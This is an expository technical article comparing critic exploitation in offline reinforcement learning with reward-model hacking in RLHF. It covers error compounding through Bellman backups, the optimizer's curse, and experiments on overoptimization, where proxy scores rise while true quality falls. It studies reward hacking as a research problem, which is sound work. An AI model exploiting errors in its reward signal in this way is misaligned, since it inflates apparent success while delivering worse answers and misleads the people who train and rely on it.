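# How critic exploitation in offline reinforcement learning differs from reward-model hacking in RLHF

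## Two ways of optimizing against a learned score

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make decisions that earn a high numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action in each situation. In the classic form, the system acts, observes the reward and adjusts its policy. Two widely used variants omit part of this loop. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses a fixed set of old records, such as patient histories or robot logs, and the system cannot try anything out during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people like. People cannot rate every answer the model produces in training, so a second model, trained on a sample of human judgments, scores them.

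In both offline RL and RLHF, the policy is trained to maximize a learned score, which is only an estimate of what its builders want. Because the estimate contains errors, the policy tends to choose options whose scores are too high. This failure is called critic exploitation in offline RL, where the score comes from a critic, and reward hacking in RLHF, where it comes from a reward model. The two failures are similar enough that researchers often carry remedies from one field to the other, but whether those remedies still work depends on how similar the failures are.

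### Offline reinforcement learning

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, use medical treatment as one of their examples. The state s is the patient's condition, as far as symptoms and tests reveal it. The action a is the next test or treatment. Each step brings a reward r(s, a), a number for how well that step went, and then the patient moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The aim is to make the expected total reward over the whole course of treatment as large as possible:

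r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The horizon is the number of decisions over which reward adds up.

A critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An accurate critic makes the rest easy, because a good policy then simply takes the action with the highest Q in every state. To learn one, most methods rely on the fact that the true values obey a recursion:

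Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of Q(s′, a′) at the next step)

A Bellman backup is an update that fits the left side of this equation to the right side. The right side contains the critic's estimate for the next step, so the critic trains partly on its own output, which is called bootstrapping. Errors in one estimate can therefore spread to others and compound.

In offline RL, the learner receives a fixed list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and gets no more data. The policy that produced the list is the behavior policy, which in the medical example is how the physicians treated their patients. A learner that only copied the physicians would stay close to the data but do no better than they did. To improve on them, it has to act differently in at least some states. Levine and colleagues write that offline RL has to answer "what if" questions.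 Standard machine learning tools handle these badly because they depend on the cases a model is used on resembling those it was trained on. When the two differ, researchers call this distribution shift.

Suppose the physicians almost never gave a double dose of some drug to patients with weak kidneys. The critic, a neural network, still estimates a value for the double dose. If that estimate is too high, the policy will recommend the double dose. A learner that could experiment would soon try it, see the harm to the patient, and lower the estimate. Offline, the dataset has no record that would correct the estimate, so the error remains. Offline learning therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a good policy would do.

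### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as a response to goals that people recognize but cannot specify, such as a helpful answer. The basic recipe has three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer, while RLHF covers qualities such as tone, style and helpfulness, for which no such checker exists.

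The human data are usually comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check for recent changes. The user prefers the second.

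To get from such choices to a score, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two responses of equal quality each win half the time. A lead of 1 point in quality gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is a learned function r(x, y), typically a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

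Simply maximizing this score would invite trouble, since the policy could drift far from ordinary text into regions where the reward model is unreliable. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it stood before RLHF:

maximize: expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses that the new policy π produces, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It equals zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient β sets the price of leaving the reference policy, so a larger β allows less change. (Notation varies: Liu and colleagues mostly write τ for this coefficient, and some papers use β for its inverse.)

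This objective has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective for each prompt into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). No choice of π affects the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_opt. The ideal policy is thus the reference policy with every probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

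A small example shows how strong that multiplication is. Suppose the reference policy gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The optimal policy gives B 45% of the time with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.2. The formula is the same whether or not B's score is accurate. If the reward model overrates a response by d, the response's probability relative to the others is exp(d/β) times what an accurate score would give, or about 148 times for d = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The reference policy imposes one firm limit, because a response to which it gives zero probability stays at zero.

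Training only approximates this solution, often with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that changes the model in small steps. Best-of-N is a simpler alternative that does not change the language model. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

The prompt in RLHF corresponds to the state in offline RL, the response to the action, and the reward model to the critic. The language model keeps writing new responses during RLHF, so in that respect the process isn't offline, but the human judgments are fixed. In the standard pipeline, people make their comparisons first, and then the policy generates thousands of responses that no person ever compares.

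### Why the top score is usually too high

Both methods search for options with high scores, which alone is enough to cause overestimation, even when the score is right on average. For example, a set of options might all have a true value of 0, with a learned score that adds an independent error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option picked at random has an expected score of 0, but the highest-scoring option has an expected score above 0 because it is the one with the largest error.

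Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) studied this effect in business decisions. Their example, reproduced on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, has three such options and an expected top score of 0.85. The expected top score rises with the number of options, to 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, according to the lookup table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 1,000 options, the integral in Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), n·∫ x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹·φ(x) dx, gives 3.24, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. All of that 3.24 is error. The growth is slow, since the expected maximum never exceeds √(2·ln n), and it scales with the noise, so halving the standard deviation of the errors halves the inflation.

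Real errors are rarely independent, because similar actions and similar responses tend to share them. Correlation reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure for 100 options drops from 2.51 to 1.77. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) covers a related case, in which someone tests many machine learning models on the same examples and keeps the winner. The expected inflation in the winner's score is never negative, even if no model is truly better than another.

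So far, taking the top score has only produced an inflated estimate, because all the options were equally good. It can also lead to a worse choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose we add one option with a true value of 1 and no error in its score, which stands for a choice that the data cover thoroughly. Taking the top score then picks a wrong option 82% of the time against 10 noisy options worth 0, and practically always against 100, so more search makes the decision worse.

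The standard remedy in offline RL is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of options that have little data. In this example, subtracting two standard deviations of error from each score leaves the reliable option at 1 and lowers the highest score among the 100 noisy options to about 0.51 on average, so the reliable option is now chosen 87% of the time. With 1,000 noisy options, the same penalty is too small, and the reliable option is chosen only 26% of the time. Pessimism also requires knowing how large the errors are, which was given in this example. A common substitute is to train an ensemble, a group of models for the same task, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty.

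The selection effect alone doesn't explain why true quality should fall as optimization continues. Suppose that true values vary too, with the same spread as the errors, and that the errors are equally large everywhere. The best-scoring of 100 options then has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true value of 1.77. With 1,000 options the expected true value rises to 2.29, so searching harder still improves the result, even though the score exaggerates it.

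Language models often show overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality declines. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran Best-of-N with a small Llama model on problems with checkable answers, so they could compare the reward model's choices with the truth. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Normally distributed errors with the same variance everywhere cannot produce this decline. Either the reward model is less reliable on the unusual responses that a wide search turns up, or it favors the wrong qualities from the start.

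### Two readings of reward hacking

Reward hacking can be read as a form of the offline RL problem. Yu and colleagues argue that a reward model is roughly right about typical responses, but that harder search selects atypical ones, which the model never learned to judge, much as the critic in the medical example never learned about the double dose. If so, limited data and distribution shift fully explain reward hacking, and pessimism should help. In their experiment, subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the same explanation and derive several existing rules for combining ensembles of reward models from a single pessimistic formula.

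The opposing view is that RLHF is a different problem, for two reasons. The first is the length of the decision problem. Much RLHF theory treats the task as a contextual bandit, in which the model gives one response to a prompt, receives a score, and faces no later states. Without a next step, there is no Bellman backup through which errors can compound.

The other reason is where the reward comes from. Offline RL ordinarily takes the rewards in its dataset as the definition of success, and only their long-run sum is uncertain. A reward model estimates what people want from raters' choices. Lambert uses this to distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, since the policy really does get better at the measure, but the measure "was never quite right". If raters are biased toward long and confident answers, more comparisons from the same raters will make the reward model learn that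 bias more precisely.

The two readings could apply to the same training run, and Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking both as a shift in the distribution of responses and as the result of optimizing a misspecified objective. But the readings lead to different predictions about which remedies would work. If the cause is shift and scarce data, new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses should bring the learned score back into line with true quality. If the raters themselves misjudge quality, the gap would remain after any number of such comparisons, and the members of an ensemble trained on their choices could all agree on a wrong score.

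## How Bellman backups compound a critic's errors

Taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result once. Offline RL repeats the inflation, because every Bellman backup builds a training target out of the critic's own estimates. In Q-learning, the most common method, a recorded transition from state s to state s′ gives the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′

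and training moves Q(s, a) toward y. The reward r comes from the data. The rest comes from the critic, and the maximum covers every action available in s′, including those that nobody ever took there.

In the medical example, suppose many records show a patient who takes a kidney test (the action a) and turns out to have weak kidneys (the state s′). A normal dose is then worth 5 and a double dose is worth 1. The critic correctly estimates the normal dose at 5, but it estimates the double dose, which never appears in the records, at 9. If the test brings no reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the test should be 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, but it is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. On the next pass through the data, the test's inflated value enters the target for whatever came before it.

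The error has now spread from the double dose, which is missing from the data, to the kidney test, which is common in it. Only records of the double dose would correct the error, because more records of the kidney test would just make the critic fit the wrong number, 8.91, more closely.

### The experiments that isolated the problem

For years researchers had called algorithms like Q-learning "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from data that another policy collected. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which a second network, the actor, learns to output the action that the critic scores highest.

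The most telling test in "Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" trained two DDPG agents side by side on identical data. One agent controlled a simulated robot and collected the data, while the other only learned from it. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable, because it could not try the actions it overrated and correct its estimates from the results.

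Better data did not fix the offline agent's value estimates. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained it on a million transitions from a trained expert, the critic overrated actions the expert never took, and the agent soon drifted to them. The estimates were still unstable on a deliberately varied dataset, made by adding heavy random noise to the actions of an agent in training. They called the cause extrapolation error. Their remedy, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones, adjusts the proposals slightly, and uses the critic to choose only among them.

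Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, described how the error spreads and named it bootstrapping error. Let ζₖ be the critic's total error after k rounds of backups, and δₖ the new error that round k introduces. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of the expected ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Each Bellman backup discounts the critic's old error slightly and adds new error to it. The new error is likely to be large for actions outside the data, because training never compares the critic's estimates for those actions with anything.

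Two of their experiments support this account. On expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a standard actor-critic algorithm earned negative returns while its critic predicted enormous positive ones. A larger dataset did not close the gap, which suggests that the problem was not ordinary overfitting, since more data should reduce that. On data from a policy that acted at random, however, standard algorithms often did well, even though such data are poor demonstrations. Random data include every action, so the maximum cannot fall on an unseen one.

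Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ is stricter than necessary because it keeps the new policy close to the behavior policy's action frequencies. If the behavior policy is nearly random, the new policy will be too. Their own method, BEAR, therefore allows any action that the behavior policy takes with non-negligible probability. In their tests, BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation, while BEAR improved on mediocre data and also learned from random data. However, Fujimoto and other coauthors reported in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) that, on data from a single behavior policy, the existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

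### How fast the error grows

The recursion allows errors to add up. To see by how much, suppose that every state offers 10 actions, which all lead to the same next state and never earn any reward, so all true values are 0. Each backup adds a fresh error to the estimate for each action, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

At the last step, the highest of the 10 estimates averages 1.54. That estimate becomes the target for all 10 actions one step earlier, where new errors raise the highest estimate by another 1.54 on average, to 3.08. After 100 undiscounted steps, the critic's estimate for the first state is about 154, give or take 6. With γ = 0.99, it is about 98.

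This inflation alone does not harm the policy. Every action in a given state inherits the same inflation, so only the latest round of noise changes their order, and here no action is better than another anyway. Inflation does harm when it is uneven. Suppose the first decision is between this noisy path and a well-documented one that really earns 10. After a single round of noise, the critic would practically never rank the worthless path higher, because that would take an error of 10 standard deviations. After 100 rounds, it practically always would. Even equal noise everywhere can mislead the policy if some paths offer more choices than others. The higher of two estimates averages 0.56, so the value of a path with two actions per state is inflated by 56 over 100 steps, compared with 154 for the path with ten.

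Errors can also multiply when the backup takes no maximum. For example, a problem might have two states, A and B, with a single action in each. A leads to B, and there are no rewards, so all true values are again 0. The critic has one adjustable weight, w, and represents A by the number 1 and B by the number 2, so it values A at w and B at 2w. The dataset contains only the transition from A to B.

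The target for A is then γ · 2w, and the critic can match it exactly by changing its weight to 2γw. But the new weight also raises the value of B, so the next target is higher again. With γ = 0.99, each refit multiplies the weight by 1.98, and 20 refits multiply it about 860,000-fold, so a starting error of 0.001 grows to more than 850. The critic matches its target exactly at every refit, so a researcher who checked only that match would not detect the growing error.

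Suppose the dataset also contained equally many transitions out of B, each ending the episode with zero reward. The best fit would then multiply the weight by 0.4γ, and the error would quickly vanish. The first dataset has no record of what happens after B, although the critic uses B's value in every target. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* how neural networks can fall into a similar loop. Raising the value of one action also tends to raise the values of similar actions, and if a target depends on one of these, the target rises too.

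### What the theory guarantees

Under strong assumptions, none of this gets out of hand. The standard analysis concerns fitted Q-iteration, which computes a target for every transition in the dataset, fits a new critic to all of them, and repeats. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a clean version of the result. After many rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

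V_max / (1 − γ)² · √( C · ln(|F|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of transitions, |F| is the number of candidate critics, and V_max is the largest possible total reward, or the largest single reward divided by 1 − γ. The coverage factor C compares how often a policy could reach a state-action pair at a given step with how often that pair occurs in the data. It is the largest such ratio over all policies, steps and pairs. If a policy could reach a pair 10% of the time at some step and the pair makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 100.

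The first factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because every round adds new regression errors, whose discounted sum can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times one round's error. The second arises because a policy that acts on the resulting critic can lose value at every step of an episode. The product of the two factors is 100 when γ = 0.9 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99. If only one decision matters (γ = 0), both factors equal 1. To keep the guaranteed bound on the loss at the same fraction of V_max, the learner needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many transitions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real system may do far better.

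The result assumes that C is finite, that the transitions are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the set of candidate critics is complete. Completeness means that applying an exact backup to any candidate always produces a candidate in the set. This condition is demanding, partly because adding candidates can break it.

The example with A and B shows why coverage isn't enough. If B leads back to itself with zero reward and the dataset contains both transitions equally often, the data cover every transition, but the best fit still multiplies the weight by 1.2γ, or about 1.19, at every round. An exact backup would give A and B the same value, which this critic can't represent unless both values are 0.

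Even a slight failure of completeness weakens the guarantee, and more data won't restore it. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied critics that are linear in given features. If the data cover the whole state space, the loss in policy performance grows in proportion to the violation of completeness. Offline data usually cover only what reasonably good policies do, and under that weaker condition the loss can grow with the square root of the violation, so a violation of 0.01 can produce a loss on the order of 0.1. They proved, using a two-step problem, that no offline algorithm can improve on the square root in general. A learner that can gather its own data avoids this extra loss.

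*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) showed that a good description of states and actions does not make these assumptions unnecessary. Researchers had known since the 1990s that particular algorithms could diverge, but this result covers every algorithm. The learner has d features in which the value of every policy is exactly linear, and data that cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even so, in some problems any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where H is the horizon.

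The construction resembles the example with A and B. Each step has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state. Transitions in the data lead into the special state, but none starts from it, so the learner has to infer its value from the ordinary states. Because of how the features combine, that value is √(d/2) times as large as theirs, and the factor applies again at every step. Suppose d = 20, H = 10, and the reward at the final step is either +1 or −1. If that reward averages 0, the value of the whole policy is 0, but if it averages 0.00001, the value is 1. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 10 billion samples.

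If H = 1, ordinary linear regression solves the same problem with a squared error proportional to d/n, so the exponential sample requirement comes entirely from having later steps. This requirement applies in the worst case, and Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples needed becomes manageable if the evaluated policy stays close enough to the data or if the features satisfy a form of completeness.

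### A billion transitions

Real datasets are not built to defeat the learner, so whether this matters in practice is a separate question. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* by removing as many other difficulties as they could. They chose four simulated robot tasks that require long sequences of decisions: rearranging eight cubes, solving two versions of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, they generated up to one billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They gave the learners exact state information instead of camera images and dropped test goals that might lie outside the data.

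Four standard methods, one of them pure imitation, were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. None solved all the tasks, even with the largest datasets, and all four failed completely on the cube tasks. Success rates often leveled off far below 100%. The data were not obviously the cause, because the same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policy.

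Larger models did not fix the problem either. Park and colleagues scaled up SAC+BC, an actor-critic algorithm that penalizes departures from recorded actions, to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the original size. Performance improved somewhat on some tasks, stalled or fell on others, and never came close to solving the cube tasks. They also varied settings including the network architecture, learning rate, batch size, regularization and number of critics, but no change helped consistently across tasks.

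To test whether backups were responsible, they built a much simpler problem called combination-lock, which has a row of H states and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, so it has to learn the right action in every state. The datasets covered states and actions uniformly, so no action was missing and pessimism was unnecessary.

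They compared two versions of Q-learning. The 1-step version uses the target given above. The 64-step version adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses the critic:

y = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ⁶³·r₆₃ + γ⁶⁴ · max Q(s₆₄, a′)

Both have the same correct answer, but one needs 64 times fewer backups than the other to carry value information from the end of the row to the start. At a horizon of 4,096, it needs 64 backups instead of 4,096.

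As the horizon grew from 256 to 4,096, performance fell faster with 1-step learning than with the other version. Both critics matched their own targets about equally well, but the 1-step critic's errors against the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. As in the example with A and B, each fit looked good while the values drifted from the truth. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates made little difference.

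The combination-lock experiment is the clearest evidence that compounding is a problem in its own right, because errors accumulated even though the task has none of the unseen actions that BCQ and BEAR deal with. It is only one toy problem, and Park and colleagues concede that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might eventually solve it with 1-step targets. They argue that compounding can make a long-horizon task impractical even when the data contain everything the learner needs.

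### Shortening the horizon

If the number of backups is the problem, an obvious fix is to use fewer. Park and colleagues did this on the robot tasks by giving SAC+BC multi-step targets, leaving the network and the rest of the training objective unchanged. SAC+BC then made much better use of large datasets on many of the tasks, and its final performance was often higher.

Success on the cube tasks instead required a hierarchical policy, in which one part picks an intermediate goal and another works out how to reach it. This shortens the policy's horizon, because neither part has to learn the whole route from a state to a distant goal. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons, and a variant of it was the only method with meaningful success on all four tasks. Still, no method mastered all of them, even with a billion transitions.

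The drawback of multi-step targets is that their 64 rewards come from whatever the behavior policy did, including its mistakes. If the policy took a good first action and then made a mistake, the target is too low for that first action. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods implicitly assume that the recorded behavior is close to optimal over short stretches.

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a more basic objection. If a learner trains only on segments of length H, two policies can look identical in every segment but have different total rewards, and no amount of data will distinguish them. In one of their examples, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each of H + 1 steps but triggers a penalty of M just after the segment ends. With H = 10 and M = 100, a learner that counts only the rewards within the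 segment ranks the greedy policy above a patient one, although the greedy policy's total reward is 11 − 100 = −89 and the patient one's is 0. In another example, the first action determines the outcome, but every training segment begins after it.

Nidadala and Guthi count multi-step targets as horizon reduction, but their examples don't really apply to the targets that Park and colleagues used. Those targets include the critic's estimate for the state after the last counted reward, so a later penalty can still affect the values of earlier states through backups. The examples do apply to methods that ignore everything after a cutoff. A learner that avoids every backup must either observe complete outcomes or risk missing late consequences.

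### Improving the policy only once

Another way to limit compounding keeps the long horizon but stops the policy from repeatedly exploiting the critic. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, first train a critic for the behavior policy itself. Its targets have the form

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the behavior policy takes in s′

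This method still uses bootstrapping, but it takes no maximum, and its targets depend on the kind of actions in the data. Once the critic is trained, the method improves the policy against it once, limiting how far the policy can move, and then stops. In the medical example, the critic would learn the value of the kidney test when physicians go on treating patients as they always have. The final policy could still choose an overrated double dose, but the dose's value would never have entered the targets for earlier decisions.

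One improvement rule samples several actions from a model trained to imitate the behavior policy and picks the one with the highest Q-value. This is Best-of-N with a critic in place of the reward model.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also explain why repeated improvement goes wrong on fixed data. If each backup makes an error ε(s, a) that depends mainly on the dataset, and so stays the same as the policy changes, the critic's value for a policy is the true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along that policy's path. The errors act as extra rewards that exist only in the critic. Each round of improvement finds a policy that collects more of them, usually by moving further from the data, where they are larger. The first worked example assumed fresh random errors at each backup, but lasting errors are worse in one respect, because a policy can be trained to exploit them. The team also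 trained separate critics on fresh data from the same behavior policy. These critics were also inaccurate for policies far from the data, but they did not systematically overrate them, so the overestimation came from reusing the same data.

A further experiment compared three ways of using the same improvement rule on simulated walking and running tasks. The one-step method improves the policy once. The multi-step method improves it several times and fully retrains the critic after each improvement. The iterative method alternates tiny updates of critic and policy, as most offline RL algorithms do. Higher scores are better, and 100 is roughly expert level.

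| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
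| Walker2d, random policy | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step method, which improves the policy only once, did clearly better on data from a medium-quality policy. On random data it lost on two of the three robots, which fits the explanation. Random behavior covers many actions, so errors are smaller, and it is so poor that a single improvement doesn't get very far. Repeated backups spread errors, but they also spread true information about distant rewards, and with good coverage the benefit can outweigh the harm. On HalfCheetah, mixing a surprisingly small share of medium data into the random data was enough to put the one-step method ahead. Gulcehre and colleagues had independently developed the same idea for problems with discrete actions. It outperformed other offline methods on Atari games after they added a term that ranks recorded actions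 from successful episodes above the rest.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) suggests that the number of policy improvements may matter less than which policy supplies the critic's targets. The researchers trained a chain of four actors, each later one moving a little further from the data than the one before, but only the first supplied actions for the critic's backups. They compared this with TD3+BC, a standard method in which a single actor both moves away from the data and supplies the backup actions. At settings that allowed fairly large moves away from the data, the last actor in the chain averaged 79.9 across nine tasks, against 41.9 for TD3+BC.

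The first actor already achieved most of that gain, scoring about 9 points below the last. That actor had taken only a quarter of the nominal step, so the actions in the critic's targets stayed closer to the recorded ones, while the final policy moved further from them than TD3+BC's did. Choi and colleagues measured these distances but not the critics' accuracy, so the result is consistent with the bootstrapping explanation but doesn't prove it. At larger settings, up to half of the largest one tested, the last actor scored no better than the first on average.

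## RLHF as a one-step problem, and where that description fails

Standard RLHF is close to a contextual bandit, because the next prompt doesn't depend on the last response. Errors can't compound through backups in a contextual bandit, and the bandit description fits RLHF well enough to rule out such compounding in the reward model. The description starts to fail once a conversation or task runs over several turns.

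### A whole response as one action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so RLHF can also be described as a long decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a 500-token response has a horizon of 500. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, uses this description.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF can treat an entire response as a single action. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, unlike giving a drug to a patient, so the environment adds no uncertainty between the first token and the last. The reward model also scores only complete responses, so the score arrives with the final token, and earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty.

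Cai (2025) recounts in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that machine translation researchers used this approach before chatbots, training systems on user feedback with a full translated sentence as the action.

For exploitation, the way the reward model learns matters more than how one counts the actions. Training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the response the rater chose, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) from the Bradley-Terry model. The target is a person's choice, and it stays the same throughout training. A critic's target, by contrast, moves whenever the critic changes.

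Suppose the reward model scores one response 2 points too high. The error may spread to similar responses, because the same network scores them all, but it never enters the target for another response the way the double dose's inflated value entered the target for the kidney test. Training on comparisons that include that response would correct its score directly, if the raters judge it accurately.

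### Training without a critic

If a response is one action, the policy can learn without a critic. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, samples a response from the current model, gets its score R, and changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes the response more probable. The number b is a baseline, such as the average score so far. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, as long as it doesn't depend on the response. Cai explains that probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline's average contribution is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

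A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average score of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the response that scored 6 has a baseline of 2 and a weight of +4, while the response that scored 1 has a baseline of 3.67 and a weight of −2.67.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared such methods with PPO on a summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset, using Llama and Pythia models. A REINFORCE-style method without PPO's extra components beat PPO in every combination of dataset and model, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher. RLOO beat both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

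One of their experiments tested bootstrapping directly. PPO's λ setting, between 0 and 1, controls how it evaluates each token. At λ = 1 it uses the actual final score minus a baseline. Lower values rely more on a critic's predictions for partly written responses. The reward achieved by training fell steadily as λ dropped from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Low values usually help in reinforcement learning because they make updates less noisy, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this matters little for a pretrained language model. Such a model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are fairly stable. PPO's clipping, which blocks overly large updates, took effect less than 5% of the time on average.

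The λ experiment measured the reward model's score, so it shows that the critic hindered optimization, but not that the resulting responses were any less prone to reward hacking. A better optimizer may exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

### Overoptimization without backups

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) provides the standard evidence that a policy can exploit a learned score without any bootstrapping. Tracking true quality during training would require people to judge responses at every stage, so Gao et al. used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained a proxy reward model on comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized language models against the proxy, using either reinforcement learning or Best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

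The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the reference policy, and fitted a curve to the gold score for each method:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − η·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − η·ln d)

The constants α and η differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the reward model. (The original notation has β for η, which here would clash with the KL coefficient.)

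The formulas imply different rates of decline. With Best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2η) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/η − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, per unit of KL divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than Best-of-N both to improve the policy and to overoptimize. The two methods looked similar when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so the methods can exploit the proxy to different degrees at the same KL divergence.

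Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score. In that setup, the penalty did no better than stopping training earlier.

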